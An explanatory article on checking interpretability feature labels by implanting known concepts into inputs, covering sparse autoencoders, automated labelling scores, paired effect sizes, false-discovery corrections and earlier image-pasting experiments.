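# Testing interpretability labels by implanting known concepts

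## What a feature is and how it gets its label

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. Researchers search those numbers for units that track something a person would recognise. A *feature* is any such measurable unit. Its value on a given input is its *activation*, and it "fires" when that value is above zero or above a threshold the researcher has set. A *label* is the short text, such as "dog" or "legal clauses", that a person or a language model attaches to a feature to describe what the feature responds to.

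People rely on these labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents that would trace a warning about a risky action back to labeled features, so that an auditor could see what triggered the warning. A wrong label would mislead the auditor. An implant test checks a label by putting a known concept into an input and measuring whether the feature fires. Such a test is needed because of how features get their labels.

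### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest feature is a single neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron in a language model as one of the intermediate dimensions of a feed-forward layer, the part of each block that transforms every token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Image networks also have neurons. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied the image classifier ResNet-50. For one check, they chose neurons with a single clear concept, such as "lizard".

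A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of neuron values in a layer and $\mathbf{v}$ is a list of weights, the direction's activation is $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}$. A single neuron is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. One way to find directions in an image network is to cut photographs into patches and cluster the network's internal vectors for those patches. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give car tyres, windows and headlights as examples of what these clusters correspond to.

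A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Given the model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes a value for each feature $i$ from a learned list of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and a learned constant $b_i$:

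$$f_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Taking the maximum turns negative numbers into zero, so each feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from whichever features are active, by adding up their learned directions $\mathbf{u}_i$ and a fixed offset $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{r} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Training minimises the squared gap between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the activations, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and also on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

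The reason for going to this trouble is *polysemanticity*: one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. When Templeton and colleagues looked through 50 random neurons by hand, the neurons typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction of its own, nearly but not exactly at right angles to the others. Suppose concept $i$ is present with strength $s_i$ and has direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. Then, leaving aside the nonlinearity, neuron $j$ takes the value

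$$h_j = \sum_i s_i\, d_{ij}$$

and it fires on every concept whose direction has a sizeable positive component along it. Cats and legal clauses can end up sharing a neuron only because the space is crowded. A single short label will then be wrong about at least one of them. Some methods respond with compound labels such as "cat OR dog", and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, sort a neuron's activations into separate clusters of meaning before describing them, which gave descriptions that correlated better with activation than single-pass ones.

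SAEs try to undo the crowding by giving each direction its own unit. Researchers still dispute how well this works. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the standard interpretability metrics for SAEs on image models did not correlate with one another, so an SAE can score well on one metric and poorly on another. The claim that an SAE feature represents a single concept is a hypothesis that someone still has to check for each feature.

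### The labelling procedure

Most current practice descends from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to label every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the procedure. The team ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, recorded each neuron's activation at every token, and kept the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4, as the "explainer", received a few of these excerpts with their activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 was then used as a "simulator", which received only the description and some evaluation text and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.

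The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. Most labels scored badly. The summary page for OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports a score of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about a third of one per cent. In layer 10 the average neuron scored 0.147. The team then searched for directions in that layer that would be easy to explain, and these averaged 0.718. Some of that increase is due to the search method, which adjusted each direction to raise this same score.

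Simulation is slow because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with tests that need less compute and applied them to SAEs. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text and showed an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens marked. They scored the resulting labels with two tests. In *detection*, a language model reads the label and a mixed set of snippets, and judges whether the feature fires on each snippet as a whole. In *fuzzing*, the model sees snippets with particular tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. They argue for yes-or-no scoring on the grounds that an SAE feature fires on less than 0.01% of contexts, so knowing when it fires is most of what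 there is to know. Writing labels this way costs about $200 per million features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful version. The explainer receives up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Evaluation uses separate articles, with up to 50 active and 50 random inactive examples, plus a set of "harder negatives", on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) is less careful, basing each description on at most five top samples. For images, Chiaburu and colleagues cut each picture into a grid, had a model caption every patch, and ran the procedure of Bills and colleagues on the captions.

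A score of 0.9 for a particular feature, from one draw of activating examples, is weak evidence about that feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed one choice in the pipeline at a time and measured how far each feature kept its score. Their measure is the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 0.75 or more counts as good and under 0.5 as poor. When they changed the explainer model, the share for detection scores was 0.75 on one language model and 0.85 on another. When they instead drew a new random set of activating examples from the same corpus, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and the share for simulation scores fell to about zero. The ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on the next. Fuzzing scores had poor reliability even when only the wording of the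 label changed. Average scores across many features stayed fairly steady throughout, so they hide the instability of individual scores.

### What the scores leave out

Even a perfectly stable score would be evidence only of a correlation, because the researcher observes which inputs go with high activation but does not vary one thing while holding the rest fixed. OpenAI conceded that its own high-scoring labels could still do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they are "simply describing a correlation".

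One problem with top examples is that they show only a feature's strongest activations. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to other tourist attractions and similar bridges. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone are concise and accurate for those examples but often miss the rest of the distribution. Sampling evenly across the activation range can instead produce labels too broad to mean much.

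Top examples also share whatever tends to accompany the concept. If a feature's twenty strongest photographs all show dogs on grass, the labels "dog" and "grass" both fit. Grass is then a *rival cue* for the label "dog", meaning something that often accompanies the labelled concept and could explain the activation instead. Held-out photographs from the same collection will mostly show dogs on grass too, so both labels will predict the activations about equally well. Random negatives don't help because they are too easy. In the example Paulo and colleagues use to illustrate detection, the feature fires on phrases such as "want to quickly circle back", while the inactive snippets include frozen pizzas and a baritone, so almost any label to do with movement would pass. The harder negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* are better, but they only cover confusions between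 concepts for which the SAE happens to have neighbouring features.

A collection of activating examples cannot include the inputs on which the feature should have fired but did not. To find such inputs, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 snippets on which a feature fires, had it write ten new snippets of the same kind, and counted how often the feature fired on the new ones. This method does not use the feature's label, so a bad label cannot cause a miss. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of 0.9 or more, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Most of the misses do not seem to be due to off-topic texts. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, against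 83% for real activating examples.

About 6% of the apparently excellent features had a serious gap. The share among all SAE features could well differ, because Tian and colleagues first dropped rare features and those that did not fire reliably on shortened snippets, which left 2,061 of 10,000. One known cause of such gaps is absorption, where, for example, a "math" feature does not fire on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead. Someone reading only the top examples of the "math" feature would have no reason to suspect the gap.

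A two-by-two table keeps these errors apart.

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept present | hit ($a$) | miss ($b$) |
| Labelled concept absent | false alarm ($c$) | correct silence ($d$) |

*Sensitivity* is the fraction of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires, $a/(a+b)$. *Specificity* is the fraction of inputs without the concept on which it does not fire, $d/(c+d)$. Top examples come only from the left-hand column, where the feature fires, and include only the strongest cases.

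Papers use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the share of firings on which the concept is present, $a/(a+c)$, which statisticians call precision. Oikarinen and colleagues call the same quantity "recall", because they treat the feature's firing as the truth and the label as the prediction. The choice of definition matters a great deal for rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of a million snippets, and a feature fires on 90 of those and on 900 others. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity, in the statistical sense, is 99.9%, yet ten out of eleven firings are on snippets without the concept. If the 90 correct firings are also the strongest, every top example will fit the label.

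This is why Oikarinen and colleagues score labels by correlation over all inputs, which depends on all four cells. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) supports a similar view. It tests metrics with two sanity checks, one for missing concept labels and one for extra ones. Scoring on highly activating inputs alone failed, as did scoring on a mix of top and random examples, and using AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks active inputs above inactive ones. Detection was the steadiest score in van der Ben and colleagues' comparison, but they ran it as an AUC over top-activating and random snippets, so it may consistently measure the wrong thing.

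### Three meanings of "faithful"

A claim about a feature is behaviourally faithful when it agrees with what the feature measurably does under test. People use "faithful" for at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the label predicts activation. Simulation and detection test this, with the gaps described above. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) defines a strict version, in which the neuron fires on every input that refers to the concept and on no others, so $b$ and $c$ in the table would both be zero.

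The claim that a feature responds to a concept itself is stronger than the claim that it fires when the concept is present, because the feature could be responding to something that accompanies the concept. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code. "Typo" and "Python bug" would both have been natural labels. But the feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, where nothing is misspelled, and it did not fire on typos in English prose. Of the three labels, only "error in code" fits all of these results. Implant tests turn this kind of check into a controlled experiment.

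Neither claim settles whether the model uses the feature to produce its output. Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation "faithful" only if it represents the model's internal computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the label "full stops" is equally accurate either way. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that causes a model to produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6.

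Setting a feature to zero can help here, provided one measures the right effect. Tatsat and Shater zeroed the top-ranked features in their monitor to see whether its predictions changed. They state explicitly that this is evidence about how the monitor works, and that showing the features control the agent's choice of action would require intervening while the model generates its answer.

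## How an implant test is designed and read

An implant test compares a feature's activation on two inputs that differ, as far as possible, in only one way. For example, a researcher takes a street photograph with no dog in it (the *host*), adds a dog, and measures how much the activation of the feature labelled "dog" changes. The pavement, grass and lighting are the same in both versions, so they cannot by themselves explain the change. But the edit also adds other things, such as fur, new edges and any marks left by the editing software, and most of the work in designing a test is ruling these out as the cause.

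### Setting up the test

The researcher should turn the label into a prediction before looking at any activations. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and asked for clear hypotheses that an experiment could refute. "This feature is about dogs" is hard to refute, because if the feature fires on a wolf, someone can defend the label by saying that wolves are similar to dogs. A better version is that the feature fires on dogs of any breed, size or position but not on leads, kennels or wolves, where firing means that activation rises by a stated amount.

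The hosts should lack the concept and should vary. The results hold for the kinds of host and implant the researcher tried, and perhaps not for others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter in a related test, where the researcher changes a network's internal values instead of its input. One compressed version of a digit-recognition network agreed with the original in 99% of trials when each internal coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 69% when the chance was 50%. The size and position of an implanted dog could plausibly matter as much, so a report of the test should state how the researcher chose them.

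An implant test should keep everything except the implant fixed. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained SAEs on a driving model that takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. They used an image editor to add stop signs and pedestrians and to turn green lights red, while keeping the motion and the instruction the same. In a separate analysis, the instruction alone accounted for 26.1% of the variation in the SAE features, recent motion alone for 24.0% and the image alone for 14.3%. If they had instead compared scenes with and without stop signs, a feature for low speed could easily have passed for a feature for stop signs, because cars near stop signs are mostly slowing down already.

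Gagvani and colleagues also kept the edits plausible. An object detector and a vision-language model chose edits to suit each scene, for example adding pedestrians only where a crosswalk was visible. Because the crosswalk is in both the original and edited versions, it alone can't cause a difference in response between them. The response could still require a crosswalk, and adding pedestrians to scenes without one would test this.

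A change in activation after adding a dog is compatible with several explanations, and each control removes one of them:

- An unrelated object of similar size, such as a suitcase, shows whether the feature responds to any new object.
- A meaningless grey patch, or a filler word in a text, shows whether it responds to the edit itself: a hard edge, some hidden background, a longer sentence.
- A rival cue, such as a lead, shows whether the feature fires without the dog.

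A rival-cue test is easy to misread because a response counts against the label. If the label "dog" is correct, the feature should fire when a researcher implants the concept of a dog, but not when the researcher implants only a rival cue, such as a dog's lead. A failure on either test is evidence against the label. Token injection is a rival-cue test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the words on which a feature fired most strongly in reasoning texts and inserted them into text that contains no reasoning. A feature for reasoning should not fire on these words there.

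The driving edits partly serve as controls for one another. A red light, a stop sign and a pedestrian are all reasons to brake, so if a feature rose for all three, "reason to brake" would be a better label than "stop sign". Ruling out the label "something new at the roadside" requires an edit that gives no reason to brake, such as adding a billboard.

Testers also have to check that the implant worked. Image editors sometimes leave out the requested object or change things elsewhere, and Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits may confound their own results. If an editor fails to add a dog and nobody notices, a feature that responds to dogs would appear to ignore them. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check. A detector and a segmentation model outline the region that should have changed, software aligns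 the original and edited pictures to cancel small shifts, and the check measures whether the changes fall mainly inside the outline.

A feature has a separate value at every token or image position, so the last choice before comparing inputs is how to reduce these values to one number per input. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over tokens. For images, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) averages over positions, which dilutes the effect of small objects. If a dog covers 4 cells of a 100-cell grid and raises the activation by 5 in each, the average rises by only 0.2. A maximum can instead overstate the effect, because it can rise slightly just from the edited text having more tokens. This is another reason to include a filler-word control of the same length.

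### Measuring the response

Write $f(x_i)$ for the activation on host $i$ and $f(x_i^{+c})$ for the activation after adding concept $c$. The *paired difference* and its mean over $n$ hosts are

$$\Delta_i = f(x_i^{+c}) - f(x_i), \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

If the grey patch also produces a change, the researcher can subtract it and report $\bar\Delta_{\text{dog}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{patch}}$.

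Activations have no natural unit, so a difference of 0.5 may be large for one feature and trivial for another. Dividing by the standard deviation of the paired differences, $s_\Delta$, gives a standardised version:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta}, \qquad t = d_z\sqrt{n}$$

The $t$ on the right is the statistic used in the usual paired significance test. Unlike $d_z$, it grows with the number of hosts, so with enough hosts a negligible response becomes statistically significant.

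*Cohen's d* divides instead by the typical spread of the activations themselves. With group sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$ and standard deviations $s_0$ and $s_1$ for the unedited and edited inputs,

$$d = \frac{\bar f_1 - \bar f_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_0-1)s_0^2 + (n_1-1)s_1^2}{n_0+n_1-2}}$$

By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, and Ma and colleagues sort features by these cut-offs. The cut-offs do not carry over to $d_z$. If both versions have the same spread and their activations correlate at $r$ across hosts, then

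$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

The two figures are equal at $r = 0.5$, but at $r = 0.9$ the paired figure is 2.2 times as large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends effect sizes that take this correlation into account for questions about change within an individual. An implant test measures this kind of change, with hosts in place of people. Ma and colleagues used a test for independent groups even though their injected texts were edited copies of the baseline texts. When the correlation is positive, this test makes a real effect harder to detect, so it should not have inflated their count of features that respond to injected words.

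Other papers use different denominators. Gagvani and colleagues divide the mean paired difference by the feature's standard deviation over ordinary driving scenes, and Kopf and colleagues divide the difference in means by the standard deviation on control images. All of these ratios are unreliable for SAE features, which are zero on almost all inputs. If a feature is zero on nearly every host, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny response produces a huge ratio. *Explainable AI for phishing URL detection*, which compares web-address classifiers, had the same problem. Some of its values of Cohen's d reached three digits, and the paper treats them as numerical artefacts.

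It is sensible to report the raw difference beside the feature's activation on natural examples, because a rise of 2 is large for a feature that reaches 3 on real photographs of dogs but small for one that reaches 40. Ma and colleagues apply this idea by counting a text that contains no reasoning as a counterexample only if it activates the feature above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples.

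The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, avoids the denominator altogether. It is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the concept gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen control. With $m$ concept inputs with activations $b_j$ and $n$ controls with activations $a_i$,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf{1}[b_j > a_i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[b_j = a_i]\right)$$

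where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Suppose the concept inputs score 0, 1.5 and 2.0 and the controls 0, 0 and 1.7. Of the nine possible pairs, the concept input wins five, ties two and loses two, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. The formula in *CoSy* leaves out the half-point for ties and would give 0.56. This matters a lot for sparse features, where most pairs may be ties at zero: a feature that never fires gets 0.5 with the half-point and 0 without it.

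AUC also ignores the pairing. If four hosts have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the implant raises each by 0.1, the AUC is only 0.63, even though every activation rose. AUC better measures whether the feature could serve as a detector than whether the implant had an effect. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a rescaled form, $|2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$, in which a feature that the concept reliably suppresses scores as high as one that it reliably activates, so anyone using that form needs to report the direction separately.

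### A worked example

In this invented example, a feature is labeled "dog" because its top-activating photographs all show dogs. A researcher takes 100 street photographs containing neither dogs nor leads and makes four edited copies of each. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 for every edit.

| Added to the photograph | Mean activation | Mean paired difference | Standardised difference ($d_z$) |
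|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | | |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Dog on a lead | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.38 |
| Lead alone | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.13 |
| Grey patch | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

If the researcher had implanted only dogs on leads, the result would have seemed to strongly support the label. The other rows show that nearly all of the response comes from the lead. Adding a lead raises the activation by 1.7 when there is no dog and by 1.8 when there is one (2.1 minus 0.3), while adding a dog raises it by only 0.1 without a lead and by 0.2 with one (2.1 minus 1.9). The label should therefore be "lead". The top photographs presumably showed dogs because leads usually appear on dogs.

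With 100 hosts, the standard error of each mean difference is $0.8/\sqrt{100} = 0.08$. The 95% interval for the dog alone runs from about −0.06 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with no response. With 1,000 hosts and the same averages, it would run from 0.05 to 0.15. The response to dogs would then be statistically significant, but still only a seventeenth of the response to leads. The response can be called negligible because the interval excludes a strong response. A non-significant result from five photographs would not justify that conclusion, because its interval would be wide enough to include a strong response.

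The flat result for the grey patch rules out a general reaction to pasted material but not a reaction to thin curved lines, so the researcher might next try a handbag strap, a rope and a cable. If those also produce rises of about 1.7, the label "lead" is too narrow and "strap or cord" would be better.

If the lead alone had given 0.3 and the other rows had stayed the same, the right label would instead have been "dog on a lead", because neither a dog nor a lead would have been enough on its own.

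### From results to diagnoses

The table below uses "dog" as the label throughout and assumes that the researcher has tried several versions of each implant.

| Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Fires on many kinds of dog; silent on leads, suitcases and patches | The label is right, as far as the test goes |
| Silent on dogs alone; fires on leads alone | The label is wrong and the rival cue is a better one |
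| Fires on poodles; silent on other dogs | The label is too broad |
| Fires on dogs and also on wolves and foxes | The label is too narrow |
| Fires on dogs and also on clocks | The feature has several meanings |
| Silent on implanted dogs; fires on real photographs of dogs on their own | The implant probably failed |
| Fires on every edit, including the grey patch | The feature responds to the editing, and the test says nothing about dogs |

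A label is too narrow if the extra inputs have something in common with the labelled ones, as wolves do with dogs. If they have nothing in common, the feature has several meanings. Dogs and sofas are a less clear case, since a feature for household things would cover both. Implanting other members of the proposed wider category and checking whether they work too settles the question.

Puri and colleagues built a similar scheme for language models from several scores. *Clarity* measures whether texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than random natural text does. *Responsiveness* measures whether natural texts that express the concept activate the feature more than natural texts that don't, and *purity* measures whether the feature activates strongly only for the concept. One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled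 "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate it do contain the word "belt". Its clarity is low because new texts about belts don't activate it, which shows that the label is too broad.

Another of their features reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity. A third feature's label correctly names its main meaning, and only its purity is low, a sign that it has several meanings. This feature would have passed an implant test of the named concept alone, because the fault only shows up on inputs the label doesn't cover.

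A researcher who suspects a failed implant should have separate evidence for it, such as a detector or human judges failing to find the dog in the edited pictures. Without such evidence, the same explanation could be used to defend any label. If the dog is plainly visible and the feature still does not respond to it, the remaining possibility is that the natural photographs contain a rival cue, not yet identified, that the edited ones lack.

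### False discoveries

The discussion so far assumes that the researcher chose one feature in advance. Researchers often scan a whole SAE for features that respond to a concept, and then many features can pass the test by chance. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 50 really respond to dogs, and the researcher accepts every feature with $p < 0.05$. If the test detects 80% of the real dog features, it finds 40. It also accepts about 5% of the other 9,950, or roughly 498, so about 93% of the 538 accepted features are false positives.

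The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes $0.05/10{,}000 = 0.000005$, which limits the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%, but weaker real responses no longer pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false discoveries and controls their expected share, called the *false discovery rate*. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, picks a tolerable rate $q$, and finds the largest $k$ for which

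$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The $k$ features with the smallest p-values pass. In the example with $q = 0.1$, if 40 features pass, the cut-off is $40 \times 0.1/10{,}000 = 0.0004$. At that level, about four of the 9,950 irrelevant features would pass by chance, or a tenth of the 40. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, and SAE features that overlap in meaning may not meet this assumption exactly.

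Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this procedure to select features for each of their language tasks. A feature can pass without being important to the model's output. In an example they chose after the main analysis, setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

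A more elaborate remedy is to pair every feature with a "knockoff", an artificial variable that imitates how the features correlate with one another but carries no extra information about the outcome. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) fitted one model to predict the sentiment of film reviews from features and knockoffs together, and kept a feature only if its weight exceeded its knockoff's by a large enough margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of 512 features passed.

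He concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest do not, but failing the test is weak evidence that a feature carries none. The guarantee also assumes that activations are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for values that are mostly zero. He tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. The method tests whether a feature helps to predict sentiment, not whether its label is right.

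Trying many implants on one feature raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many features does. Ma and colleagues inserted words in at least six ways and classed each feature by its strongest response. Six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. They also required a Cohen's d of at least 0.2, which helps if the samples are large. With 1,000 texts per group, chance moves d by only about 0.045. With 50 texts per group, chance moves d by about 0.2, so the requirement gives little protection. Picking the strongest of several results also tends to exaggerate the effect, so the implant with the strongest response should be measured again on new hosts.

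Checking results as they come in can also cause false discoveries. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed beforehand, so a researcher who checks after every batch and stops when the answer looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee proposes *confidence sequences*, intervals that have a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. The simple version produces wide intervals. In one of his experiments, it took 1,141 runs to establish that agreement was at least 90%, while a version that adapts to the observed variation took 64.

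He also corrects for the bias introduced by searching for counterexamples. If a feature for dogs fires on a rope, a researcher would naturally try more ropes, but the average over all trials then overstates how often the feature fails. In his scheme, the researcher keeps drawing some trials from the original plan and gives less weight to the kinds of trial that the search has made more common, so the average still estimates how often the feature fails under the original plan.

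These corrections do not help if "no effect" is the wrong baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, reports a similar exercise on a language model with random, untrained weights. An uncorrected analysis using 300 film-review sentences still found internal signals correlated with sentiment. A correction for multiple tests should remove those signals, but it would not remove effects that are well beyond chance but no larger than those an untrained network produces.

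Implants are likely to produce such effects even in an untrained image network, because it still transforms pixels. Pasting a large dark dog into pale street scenes will shift many of its units in a consistent direction on every host image, with a tiny p-value. Running the same implants on an untrained copy of the network gives a fairer baseline, and only the part of the response beyond that baseline supports the label "dog".

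## Adding an object to a real image, or taking it out

Researchers added things to photographs to test explanations of image networks years before language models began labeling neurons. Most of these early experiments tested an explanation of the network's answer rather than the label of a single feature. They are still relevant to labels because they show how hard it is to plant a cue and know what the network does with it.

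### Captions, pasted dogs and copied fragments

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a network's answer. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures by their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary becomes the feature for "striped", so the researcher starts with a label and builds a feature to fit it. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which moving the activations slightly in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

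Any set of pictures yields a direction, even a random set, so a high score on its own proves little. Kim and colleagues wanted a case where they knew roughly what the network was using. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. In one training set the caption always matched the picture. In the others, a random word replaced the right one with a fixed probability, which differed from set to set. They trained one network on each of the four sets and tested them all on photographs without captions. If a network had been relying on the captions, its accuracy should fall.

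All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even the one trained with captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, accuracy on photographs without captions rose as the training captions became noisier, which suggests that the networks trained with reliable captions had relied on them. In both classes, TCAV's scores for the picture matched these results.

The cab result shows that a network may make little use of a cue planted in its training data, even if the cue is perfectly reliable. The caption-free test isn't conclusive either, because a network that used both the picture and the caption could still do well without the caption. Kim and colleagues therefore call their ground truth approximate.

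They also tried *saliency maps*, which shade each pixel by its apparent importance to the network's answer. Fifty people looked at photographs with their maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had influenced the network's answer. People were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used objects instead of captions. They pasted cut-out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object was between a third and half the size of the scene and was placed at random. They made 1,000 pictures for every pairing, 100,000 in all, and left out scenes that already contained one of the ten objects. They then trained one network to name the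 object and another to name the scene. Every object appeared equally often in every kind of scene, so the object did not help identify the scene.

| Test picture | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing gives 10%, so each network depended entirely on its own part of the picture. An explanation that gives a pasted dog the same importance in both networks must be wrong about at least one of them.

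Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. They pasted a dog into every bamboo-forest picture and into every picture of a growing number of other scene classes. When dogs appeared in one to six of the ten classes, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When dogs appeared in seven or more, removing it lowered accuracy by two points at most. So a network can learn to use a dog as evidence for a bamboo forest. A researcher who saw only natural-looking examples of its "bamboo forest" class would have no reason to suspect this.

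Yang and Kim then tested TCAV and several kinds of saliency map. TCAV and Grad-CAM, a map based on the network's last convolutional layer, correctly showed the largest difference between the object network and the scene network. Guided Backpropagation outlined the dog whether or not it mattered to the network. Yang and Kim also adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it hardly changed the network's output. For over 80% of the pictures, most of the methods still gave the patch much more importance than the pixels it covered, which would lead someone reading the maps to conclude wrongly that the network was using the dog.

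These experiments don't check feature labels, because their known answer concerns what affects the network's output. Yang and Kim started all their networks from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection whose classes include many dog breeds. The scene network may well have kept a feature that fires on dogs, even though dogs no longer affected its answer. The label "dog" would then be correct for that feature, but only measuring the feature's activation could confirm this.

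Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, came closer to testing labels. They described each neuron with a logical combination of concepts, such as "animal AND NOT dog" (a hypothetical example). They chose each description by measuring how much the image regions where the neuron was active overlapped with the regions the concepts occupied. Such a description gives more to test than a single word does. If the example description is right, pasting a cat into an image should activate the neuron, and pasting in a dog should not.

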